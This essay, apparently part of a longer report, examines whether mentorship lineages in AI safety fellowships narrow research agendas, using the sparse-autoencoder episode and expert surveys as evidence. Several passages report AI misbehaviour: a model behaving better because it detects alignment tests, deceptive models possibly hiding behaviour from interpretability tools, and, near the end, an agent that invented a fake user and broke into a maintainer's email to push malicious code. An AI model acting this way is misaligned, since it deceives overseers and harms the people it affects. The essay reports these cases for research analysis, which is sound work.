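Even if mentored research turned out to be narrow, mentors would be the cause only if newcomers would otherwise have worked on a wider range of things. Kidd and Wentworth both suspect that if every fellowship closed and funders gave newcomers money to pursue their own ideas, the newcomers would mostly repeat the same few mistakes.

Wentworth trained about a dozen people at MATS in the summer of 2022 and got the impression that most newcomers start with the same bad ideas. He guessed that about 75% of those with a background in machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, which it might do by interpreting another model's internals or pointing out problems in its plans. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. Those who prefer theory often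 reinvent methods in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior, as Wentworth once did.

If 75% of a group have the same idea, the effective number of ideas in the group can't exceed

1 / 0.75² ≈ 1.8,

however original everyone else is. A funder who backed all of them would own a large number of bets that mostly won or lost together. Mentors could then make the field more varied simply by sending newcomers in different directions. In terms of the earlier calculation with 100 researchers, unmentored newcomers would already have highly correlated errors, so lineages would have much less independence to destroy.

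But this 1.8 is not comparable with the 4.4 for MATS scholars, because "Train an AI to help align AI" is a very broad category. It might include many of the scholars in oversight, control and interpretability, whom MATS counted in two different tracks. One researcher told Wentworth that these ideas were not bad, and that each was an entire research topic with its own open problems. If each is counted as a separate topic, the same newcomers look much more varied.

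Wentworth called these impressions highly subjective and tentative, and they come from someone who thinks most of the field is working on the wrong problems. People can also converge on an idea because it is good. Training AI systems to help with alignment may be the most obvious sensible plan when those systems are improving quickly.

People don't keep their first ideas forever, so we should compare mentored and unmentored people after several years rather than on their first day. Wentworth thought that newcomers usually took about five years to reach something plausibly useful, and that his part of MATS had saved the typical participant about three of them. Participants attacked each other's plans, and most changed direction several times. Someone working alone might abandon the common idea in the third year, while someone hired to develop a mentor's version of it might still be doing so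 in the fifth. Wentworth guessed that people mature more slowly in organizations committed to a specific agenda than in those where colleagues hold varied views.

One of Wentworth's exercises shows how hard it is to separate good teaching from influence. Participants spent two days learning to predict what he would say about a plan, and a third day learning to predict what Yudkowsky would say. A commenter worried that this habit had done more harm than good in alignment, because people who imagined Yudkowsky's objections began to think in a crude version of his concepts. Wentworth replied that the exercise was meant to keep the mentor's views separate from the participants' own. When he disagreed with participants, they sometimes told him they had predicted his objection, which implied they had considered it and still disagreed.

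This is encouraging, although the mentor is our only source for it. Even people who are cautious about adopting their mentor's views may learn to reject the same plans for the same reasons. This saves the field years of work if the reasons are good, but if they are bad, a dozen people have learned to overlook the same opportunity.

Newcomers can also converge before they have a mentor. One person who entered the field through effective altruism and career advice recalled believing for the first six months that alignment meant getting good at machine learning engineering and then working on interpretability or scalable oversight at a company like Anthropic. Finding other views took deliberate effort. This is only one person's experience, but it fits Ahmed's account of career advice and web forums. A mentor who then took this person on for an interpretability project would have been confirming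 a choice the person had already made.

### Funders, employers and the need for results

Funders are an obvious alternative explanation, since Transformer described the donors as close-knit. Kidd has acknowledged that funders' preferences influence MATS's mix of mentors, so some of the apparent influence of mentors may come from the funders who pay for their trainees.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, gives a reason to doubt that funders explain everything. It records only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, but its count of mechanistic interpretability papers rises from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. By its measure, interpretability gets about 37 times as much research attention as its grants would predict. Grants labelled for interpretability are very unlikely to have caused that much growth.

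But the labels are misleading here too. The database assigns $326 million to field-building, which includes fellowships. If a donor pays for a fellowship and a third of the fellows study interpretability, none of that money counts as an interpretability grant. Salaries at Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't count as grants either, and the database covers only the events its compiler found. Funders may have had much more influence than $1 million suggests, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

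Agent foundations looks like a clearer case of funders shaping the portfolio. According to the same history, abstract theories of agents stopped convincing donors once large neural networks became the most likely route to powerful AI, and recorded events in the area became rare after 2021. But researchers could see the same models improving, so donors and mentors may both have been reacting to that progress, with neither group leading the other.

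In the database, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and governments provided most of the recorded grants from 2024 to 2026. This shift partly tests whether a few donors' tastes were the main cause of concentration. If they were, the portfolio should broaden over the next few years, though not by much if governments ask the same experts for advice.

Employers also have influence, often through mentors. MATS says most fellows in the OpenAI stream will work on something that fits their mentor's ongoing research. That research presumably has to be useful to OpenAI, so a fellow who stays on the topic may be following the company's needs as much as the mentor's beliefs. One critic of MATS's selection process argues that large, growing organizations mainly want staff who can carry out existing plans. A programme that acts as a hiring pipeline will therefore face pressure to train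 such staff, even if the field has a greater shortage of people who can choose a direction.

Selection can make trainees more alike for reasons that have little to do with mentors. In three cohorts, MATS found that scores on CodeSignal, a coding test, predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 70% to 78% of the time. But among admitted fellows, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. This is partly to be expected, because most admitted fellows have good scores, so their scores vary little. The test may still keep out people with different strengths who would have done just as well.

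Mentors seem to want different kinds of people. The same analysis found that interpretability streams gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams valued software engineering and soft skills. But *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* notes that MATS used a single overall score for every empirical stream in its first centralized review. Using one score could produce a more uniform group of fellows than the mentors would have chosen separately.

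Scholars also need visible results. In winter 2023-24, over 60% still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment when the programme ended. This gives them a good reason to prefer projects that will certainly yield a paper, whatever their mentors think. One MATS mentor found most of the projects at a recent poster session rather shallow, and suggested that easily visible work benefits scholars' careers most, even when their mentors would like them to spend the time thinking.

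That mentor interned with Owain Evans in 2017 and spent three months mainly sitting and thinking about AI safety, which led to a few blog posts. The mentor believes this helped later, and for a recent cohort picked people who seemed happy to do the same. If many mentors did this, short programmes would put less pressure on trainees to choose safe projects.

But some of the pressure comes from mentors. One applicant, who was new to AI and had no PhD or coding skills, looked for a stream with time to think and write, but found that most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses. When Rocket and colleagues asked mentors about the benefits of mentoring, the most common answers included advancing their own projects and helping new researchers. That is reasonable, since mentors are busy and will give more attention to a project they care about. But it means the mentor's interests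 and the trainee's need for a quick paper often lead to the same kind of project.

### How to separate mentors' influence from the rest

Different causes can produce the same career. Someone joins an interpretability stream and still works on interpretability three years later. They may have wanted to work on it all along, or their mentor may have convinced them, or that may be where the jobs were.

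MATS could tell these explanations apart with a small change to its matching process. Applicants already rank the streams. Suppose two applicants rank the same stream first, it has one place left, and the mentor thinks they are about equally good. MATS could draw lots for the place and send the other applicant to the next stream on their list. Several years later, it could check what both were working on.

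| If this matters most | Where the two people end up |
|---|---|
| The mentor's influence | Each works on the agenda of the stream they joined |
| Their earlier interests | Both work on the agenda they ranked first |
| Funders and employers | Both work where the money and jobs are, whichever stream they joined |

Mentors would lose little by choosing between closely matched applicants by lottery, because application data predict performance so poorly that such choices are already nearly random. If 60% of the lottery's winners were still working on the stream's agenda after three years, compared with 30% of the losers, a test with about 40 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS already has 527 alumni, so it could find enough closely matched applicants over several cohorts, though the results would take years.

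Weaker comparisons are possible now, because some programmes give mentors less control over the choice of project. A comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* mentions impressive projects at the camp that did not come from established mentors. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) says its fellows carried out a project of their choice, with guidance from supervisors. Mentor control also varies between streams within MATS. MATS's *Team Shard* describes mentors who talk through project ideas with scholars and then expect them to work things out mostly on their own between meetings.

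If mentors narrow the field, people from more directive streams should stay closer to their mentors' agendas than people from these freer ones. But independent-minded people probably prefer the freer programmes, which would produce the same difference even if mentors had no narrowing effect. GovAI's fellows are also a poor comparison group for interpretability trainees because they work on governance.

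MATS's decision to cut interpretability's share of places is another possible test. Papers on mechanistic interpretability reached their highest recorded number in 2025, the year the cut took effect. This suggests that the area's growth didn't depend on how many places one programme gave it. But papers take time, and a programme with 77 scholars is small compared with a literature that also includes work from universities and companies. A more useful test would be whether members of that cohort later worked on interpretability less than members of the winter 2023-24 cohort did.

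All of these tests concern agendas. To study assumptions, a programme could ask fellows for probabilities on concrete questions before they met their mentors and again a year later, and ask the mentors the same questions. These could include whether a particular monitoring method will still work on the next generation of models, and whether those models will conceal important steps when they write out their reasoning.

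If fellows moved towards their own mentor's answers and away from those of other mentors, that would be strong evidence that beliefs spread through lineages. If everyone moved the same way regardless of mentor, a shared influence, such as new experiments or online discussions, would be the more likely cause. Once the correct answers were known, the programme could also estimate how strongly people's errors correlate within and between lineages.

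## Whether lineages correct their own mistakes

A false belief does more damage the longer people hold it. Suppose ten researchers adopt a method that doesn't work, and their number doubles every year as they take on trainees. If they notice after one year, they have wasted ten researcher-years. After three years they have wasted 10 + 20 + 40 = 70, and after five years 310. A group that stayed at ten people would have wasted only 50 in five years, so slow correction does more damage in a field that grows through mentoring.

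A lineage might be slow to correct its mistakes for several reasons. Trainees who need an endorsement may not want to tell their mentor that the mentor's favourite method has failed. People who have spent two years mastering a technique lose much of the benefit of that work if they drop it. And if everyone who reviews a paper uses the same technique, they may ask whether the new version beats the last one but never whether it beats something much simpler. But the people who know a method best are often the first to see what is wrong with it.

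### What happens after a star scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They took the papers each scientist published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used an algorithm to find other papers on the same narrow topics. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

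After a star's death, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. People who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Judged by citations, the extra papers were unusually good. Outsiders' output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of these outsiders were new to the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research, much of it from outside the subfield.

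The stars had rarely kept outsiders away directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. The star's collaborators may also have discouraged newcomers after the star died. Among subfields that had lost one of the more highly cited stars, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where researchers collaborated loosely and 7% where they formed a tight clique, though the difference could be due to chance.

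The study doesn't measure error, so this result is weaker evidence against lineages than it looks. The newcomers mostly added to earlier work without overturning it, and their total output didn't increase, so other subfields lost the papers that this one gained. The collaborators may have published less because they had lost a gifted colleague. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping could help a very young field, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's results.

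### When the same people confirm a finding

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) come closer to measuring error. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene in human tissue, then checked the direction of each effect against a very large set of robot-run experiments that weren't designed to support anyone's theory.

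Their main analysis covers 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent result in the robots' experiments. For each claim, they measured how far a few authors dominated the papers about it. The odds that a claim replicated were 0.36 times as high for the most centralized community as for the least centralized. For example, if a claim from the least centralized community had an 80% chance of replicating, one from the most centralized would have about a 59% chance. Claims were also more likely to replicate when separate teams had studied them, and when those teams had used different methods.

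The most worrying result is that a seemingly well-established claim was about as likely to replicate as one that had appeared in a single paper if all its support came from a centralized community. Two papers on the same claim also agreed more often if they shared an author (98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% if they didn't).

Centralization may not be what causes the errors. Other teams may have tested some of these claims, failed to confirm them, and never published, leaving the original group as the only one with papers on the subject. Danchev and colleagues also point out that people who work together repeatedly tend to be more productive, so breaking up their collaborations would sacrifice some of that productivity.

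### How far biomedicine resembles alignment

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, and alignment's is very different. The stars they studied were 61 years old on average when they died, and worked in a mature field with one dominant funder. Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda about it. A field growing that fast has plenty of newcomers, but it is unclear whether they bring their own ideas or get them from the mentors who let them in.

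Short fellowships probably make it easier to drop a flawed method, because fellows have used it for only twelve weeks. But that is barely long enough to get the method working, let alone to compare it fairly with the alternatives, and a negative result may not impress employers.

Alignment has no equivalent of the robots' experiments for testing its biggest claims. But researchers can already run a decent test of some of its tools by checking whether they beat simpler ones at a useful task. One lineage ran this test on its own favourite method, sparse autoencoders.

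### How sparse autoencoders spread

A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so people can't read the list directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It turns an activation x into a set of strengths fᵢ, most of them zero, and uses these to build an approximation x̂. In the simplest version, training minimizes

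‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term penalizes a poor approximation, the second penalizes using many dictionary entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped each entry, or feature, would correspond to one concept a person could name. Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, and briefly released a version of its model Claude with that feature turned up.

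Two teams introduced the method for language models in 2023, one at Anthropic and one that included Hoagy Cunningham. A former MATS participant remembers Cunningham working on SAEs at MATS that year. By the following summer, Cunningham was publishing with Anthropic's interpretability team, as its *Circuits Updates* (2024) show.

Mentoring then helped to make SAEs popular. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the excitement to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he mentored. Nanda writes in his 2025 call for applicants, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, that in earlier rounds he was mainly interested in SAE projects.

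The method's popularity then became an argument for it. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum commenter who had heard about some bad results guessed that half of mechanistic interpretability was work on SAEs, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. But the number of researchers is much weaker evidence for the method if many of them took it up because a few respected people recommended it.

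### The tests that changed the team's mind

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team mostly judged progress by how closely an SAE approximated a model's activations using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score was useful for.

So the team tried a practical task. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether SAEs could help detect users asking a model for something harmful. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a low-compute classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training), then tested them on different prompts with jailbreaks that neither had seen.

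The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the new prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect on both old and new prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also got worse when the team gave them the SAE's approximation in place of the original activations, which suggests that the approximation had lost relevant information.

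The SAEs did help clean up the data by showing, for example, that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting details, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool but stopped prioritizing basic research on them, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

Besides this experiment, Nanda cited failures on other tasks, a growing list of technical flaws, and the fact that the few successes seemed contrived. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that SAEs failed to beat strong simple methods at detecting concepts under difficult conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win and that promising results had fooled them repeatedly. Each time, the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a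 good alternative.

Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who worked on subliminal learning, thought the harmful-prompt test was the wrong one. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at it, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts won't necessarily perform better on new data. He thought some of the bad news applied to interpretability in general, since simple methods that involve no interpretation had worked so well. Nanda replied that a method the field had invested in so heavily should be useful for tasks people care about, and that finding such tasks shouldn't be this hard.

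That December, Nanda, Smith and their colleagues extended the lesson to their whole research programme. They wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring SAEs against their own internal scores. They now recommend choosing a concrete task early, trying the simplest methods first, and checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of its alignment tests, partly because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective method used a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

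### What users have found since

Later work has mostly narrowed the case for SAEs without ending it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are relatively poor at acting on concepts researchers have already chosen but good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, which would explain both the good and the bad results. Nanda and Smith reached much the same view. They credit SAEs with discovering, among other things, that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing.

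Even this advantage is uncertain. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also detect accidental patterns in data, and Marks reported that an ordinary search of the training data did well in a game where researchers had to uncover a model's hidden goal.

The most damaging recent evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading kinds of SAE found only 7% to 9% of those features but still captured about 71% of the variation in the data, a respectable score on the usual measure. This supports the DeepMind team's view that it had been tracking the wrong measure.

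Some results favour SAEs. Nanda and Smith mention a study in which SAEs were better at spotting personal information, although not when all the text was in English. One Stanford group found that simple methods beat SAEs at steering a model's behaviour, but a later paper claims that SAEs can win. People outside a lineage also have students and favourite methods. *Methodological disaster zone* describes a musical exchange over the steering dispute in which the Stanford group's advisor, Christopher Potts, joked about being duty-bound to defend his students.

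### Who raised the doubts first

Outsiders did foresee the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), if we count general scepticism. One critic had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research priorities. Replying to Nanda and Smith four years later, this critic called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, whose team at Anthropic had helped to develop SAEs. But someone who doubts a whole field will be right whenever any part of it disappoints, and a trainee couldn't have used those early doubts to predict which SAE experiment would fail.

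Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, was more specific. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would and wouldn't achieve. When the paper came out later that month, Casper praised its experiments in *EIS XIII* (2024) but said it had fallen short of those expectations, and worried that Anthropic's approach was better at making the company look safe than at making its models safe. Casper wrote this ten months before the DeepMind team changed its priorities.

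Insiders were openly discussing the problems by the end of that year. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a major machine learning conference, Nanda (2024) assessed the evidence for the method and its biggest weaknesses. About a month later, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discussed SAEs' flaws at length. Its co-authors included Nanda, Casper and several Anthropic researchers, so by then the method's critics and developers overlapped.

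At least one useful warning came from a trainee and got little attention. The former MATS participant who remembered Cunningham had compared several simple methods in 2023. The best one subtracted the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another, and it worked well for both classifying text and steering a model. The results appeared in a single figure of a larger paper. The participant now thinks the comparison should have been its own paper, although it didn't include SAEs.

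Nanda and Smith thank many people who had made the same points earlier, including Casper, Potts, Marks, and their DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah. Members of the lineage evidently listened to people outside it, but these doubts changed their priorities only after they had tested the method themselves and seen it underperform.

### Quick correction or a crowd changing direction?

This is close to an ideal case for defenders of lineages. Less than two years after SAEs were a new idea, one of their main promoters gave them lower priority, whereas the mistaken stomach study of 1954 misled doctors for decades. Nanda's authority probably helped. Within seven weeks in early 2025, he published the call telling MATS applicants that he was less excited about SAEs, the reflections on the failed comparisons, and the team's change of priorities. After that, a trainee who wanted to drop SAEs had nothing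 to fear from him. Trainees could also keep using their skills, since knowing how to work with a model's activations is just as useful for probes and steering.

A critic could point out that many trainees took up SAEs when their mentor was enthusiastic and had reason to leave when he wasn't, so both decisions depended heavily on one person's judgement. He seems to have been largely right this time. But if Marks is right about the harmful-prompt test, some people may have left partly because of a result that is weak evidence about SAEs. Zollman's simulations show a similar danger, in which everyone can see the same discouraging results and stop investigating.

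The pragmatic approach could become the next fashion. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that it is spreading, and that work that improves a measurable score is crowding out work that explains how models operate. The approach has met some resistance. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared on the same forum within a week of the pragmatic manifesto, and people are clearly still studying SAEs. So not everyone in the field changed direction, but public posts can't show how many trainees made up their own minds.

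MATS and the mentors probably have records they could use to check why trainees left SAE research, starting with when each one left. If trainees were responding to their own experiments, some should have begun moving away from SAEs in 2024, at different times and for different reasons. If they were following Nanda, most would have left soon after February 2025, including those whose SAE projects were going well. MATS and the mentors could also compare these trainees with SAE researchers of similar experience who had other mentors and could read the same papers. A much higher rate of departure among Nanda's trainees would point to his influence.

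Where they went also matters. If 20 people left SAEs and spread evenly over five agendas, the effective number of agendas among them would rise from 1 to 5. If 16 of them instead joined one agenda and the other four each chose a different one, it would rise only to 400/260, or about 1.5, and the group would still be concentrated, but on a new agenda. In other sciences, the most successful protégés tend to leave their mentor's topics, but that is weak evidence of independence if the mentor is leaving at the same time.

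Old project notes might be the most revealing evidence. If several trainees had found by early 2024 that SAEs lost to simple methods, but assumed they were doing something wrong, the lineage had the evidence a year before it acted. If nobody had made the comparison, the problem was a lack of testing, and requiring every project to compare its method with a simple alternative would do more good than changing mentors.

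SAEs are an easy test of self-correction because the mentor changed his mind. A harder test would be to take methods that did badly in outside comparisons while their leading mentors kept defending them, and count how many trainees published the negative results anyway and still found work in the field.

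## How uncertain researchers are about which agendas matter

The DeepMind team compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods and found that the autoencoders underperformed. Nobody can run a comparison like that to find out which agenda will make much more capable AI systems safe. If researchers knew, programmes should send nearly every newcomer to the mentors working on that agenda, and uniform training would be efficient. The less researchers know, the more the field gains by spreading newcomers across agendas, and the more it loses if every mentor passes on the same guess.

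### Two ways for an agenda to fail

Researchers may never get an agenda's methods to work. Or they may get them working and find that this does little to prevent the harm they had in mind. The chance that an agenda helps is therefore

P(helps) = P(works) × P(matters if it works).

Suppose one agenda has an 80% chance of working and a 25% chance of mattering if it does, while another has a 25% chance of working and an 80% chance of mattering if it does. Each has a 20% chance of helping. Now suppose a pilot project could settle whether an agenda's methods work. A successful pilot would raise the first agenda's chance of helping from 20% to 25%, and the second's from 20% to 80%. The second agenda is the better subject for a pilot, but three out of four such pilots would fail, so a trainee who needs a paper would be wise to avoid it.

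Whether an agenda's success matters depends on which danger is real. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three things people mean by alignment: AI systems that reliably do what people ask, AI systems that don't make social problems worse, and AI systems that don't try to take over. Progress on one can set back another. Someone worried about misinformation wants models to invent fewer facts. Someone worried about takeover may object, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is more capable, and so more dangerous if it has bad aims. The earlier rule for dividing 100 researchers counted work on the wrong agenda as worth nothing, but such work may do harm.

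Success can also fail to matter for a happier reason, which is that the problem was never as hard as people thought.

### How experts rated 105 research areas

The most detailed recent evidence is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate technical areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings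 to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
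| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency, a part of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

The experts rated eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's problem in Wentworth's story, as slightly more important and slightly less tractable than debate, Bob's problem. His story depends on that ordering, but the differences are a quarter of a point or less, and only eight to ten people rated each area.

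Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring dangers, while theoretical work ranked low. The definitions partly explain this. Two years is a short time for theory. Under the threshold for severe harm, a disaster that kills 101 people counts the same as one that kills everyone, so an area that would only help prevent a takeover gets no extra credit for the scale of that harm.

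The ranking is also fragile, because the 105 areas averaged only about five assessments each. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth.

The disagreements are more informative than the ranking. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Their average of 3.43 and variance of 2.95 are possible only if nobody chose the neutral 3. Four or five agreed that the area was important, and the rest disagreed. O'Brien and colleagues had asked people to rate only areas they knew, so this was a split among specialists. The survey closed the same month the DeepMind team published its negative results. A newcomer choosing an interpretability mentor then could have heard opposite advice from equally qualified people.

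By contrast, specialists largely agreed that it was important to validate interpretability methods and put them to use. The areas with the most agreement all ranked in the top 15, though an average close to 5 leaves little room for disagreement.

### Surveys of the field's leaders and its wider community

A year later, disagreement extended beyond technical areas to the size of the risk. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit in early 2026 estimated the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median was 25%, the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

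These people also disagreed about whether preventing AI takeover should get more of the community's resources. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more, and the rest towards less. When asked to name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Many preferred advocacy and policy. They may think technical research is important but already better resourced than other work. Still, a newcomer who asked this group which alignment agenda to join might often be told to work on something other than alignment research.

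The sample probably understates the range of opinion. One commenter guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that the invitees had been sent memos promoting some of the priorities they then endorsed. An organizer replied that attendees had decided by vote which memos became prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the main cluster, and an attendee thought about half of them had been decently represented.

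CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) asked whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. The answer bears directly on whether this large agenda would matter, because tools that deceptive systems can evade could work well on ordinary models and fail on the ones that people most need to catch. In an open online poll, 84% agreed that deceptive systems will be able to hide such behaviour. A panel of 14 researchers was close to evenly divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist expected trouble only if developers trained strongly against the tools or gave the AI a lot of influence over training. But CaML works on compassion in AI systems, and it chose a panel with an unusual interest in animals and extreme suffering, so the split may not reflect the views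 of interpretability researchers.

### Is alignment nearly solved?

Researchers disagree most sharply about how much alignment research is still needed. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, who then ran a safety programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He gave the lower figure even assuming no further progress in alignment.

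Garriga-Alonso sets out the optimistic case in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. Models learn what people consider good and bad from their training text, and further training mostly makes them better at following their developers' intentions. They sometimes cheat, but less than Garriga-Alonso would have expected, and they usually admit it when asked. In one experiment, researchers trained a model against a simple lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector. If each generation of models is aligned, it can help supervise the next. Garriga-Alonso is not fully convinced of this, but thinks that today's tools will probably be enough, and would rather people worked on problems such as animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and the concentration of power.

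Part of the argument is that nobody has seen models planning a takeover in their written reasoning, which seems mostly honest. Ten different agendas could share the same flaw if they all rely on the assumption that this reasoning is honest.

Several prominent researchers accept much of the good news but reject the conclusion. Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger said that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to start failing once systems reach that level.

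Paul Christiano is even more worried. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a user to argue its side and broke into the maintainer's email. This behavior seems inconsistent with Garriga-Alonso's view of models as nice and somewhat naive. But the agent was trying to complete the task it had been given, so the episode is better evidence of reckless obedience than of a hidden wish for power.

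In an interview a few days later, Christiano put the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

### Disagreement and ignorance

Experts can disagree because nobody knows the answer, or because some of them know it and the others are wrong. Even in the second case, funders and newcomers can't tell who is right.

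Suppose half of all mentors are 90% sure that agenda A is right, and the other half are 90% sure of agenda B. Suppose also that progress on an agenda grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so four times as many people make twice as much progress. Each mentor would then want 99 out of 100 newcomers on their own agenda. A funder who can't tell which half is right should split the newcomers evenly, and can do so by giving both halves the same number of trainees. Confident, even stubborn lineages can therefore produce a field spread across both agendas, provided somebody chooses mentors from both camps.

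Untested agreement among mentors is more dangerous than disagreement. If every mentor is 90% sure of agenda A because of an argument that none of them has tested, surveys will show a consensus and nobody will see a reason to work on other agendas, even though the field knows no more than it would if mentors disagreed.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the claims people make in debates about existential risk from AI. Factual claims made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the points of disagreement. Causal models, or views of what leads to what, accounted for 37% of the disagreements, forecasts for 25%, and questions of value for 16%. So better reporting of what today's models do would settle only some of the argument. Leike and Garriga-Alonso could accept the same experimental results and still disagree about what will happen when models become much more capable.

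This kind of disagreement is slow to resolve. If each new model behaves better than the last, Garriga-Alonso's view gains support, but people who expect trouble only from superhuman systems have little reason to change their minds, and they may still be right. A lineage could therefore hold either view for years without seeing a result that forces its members to reconsider.

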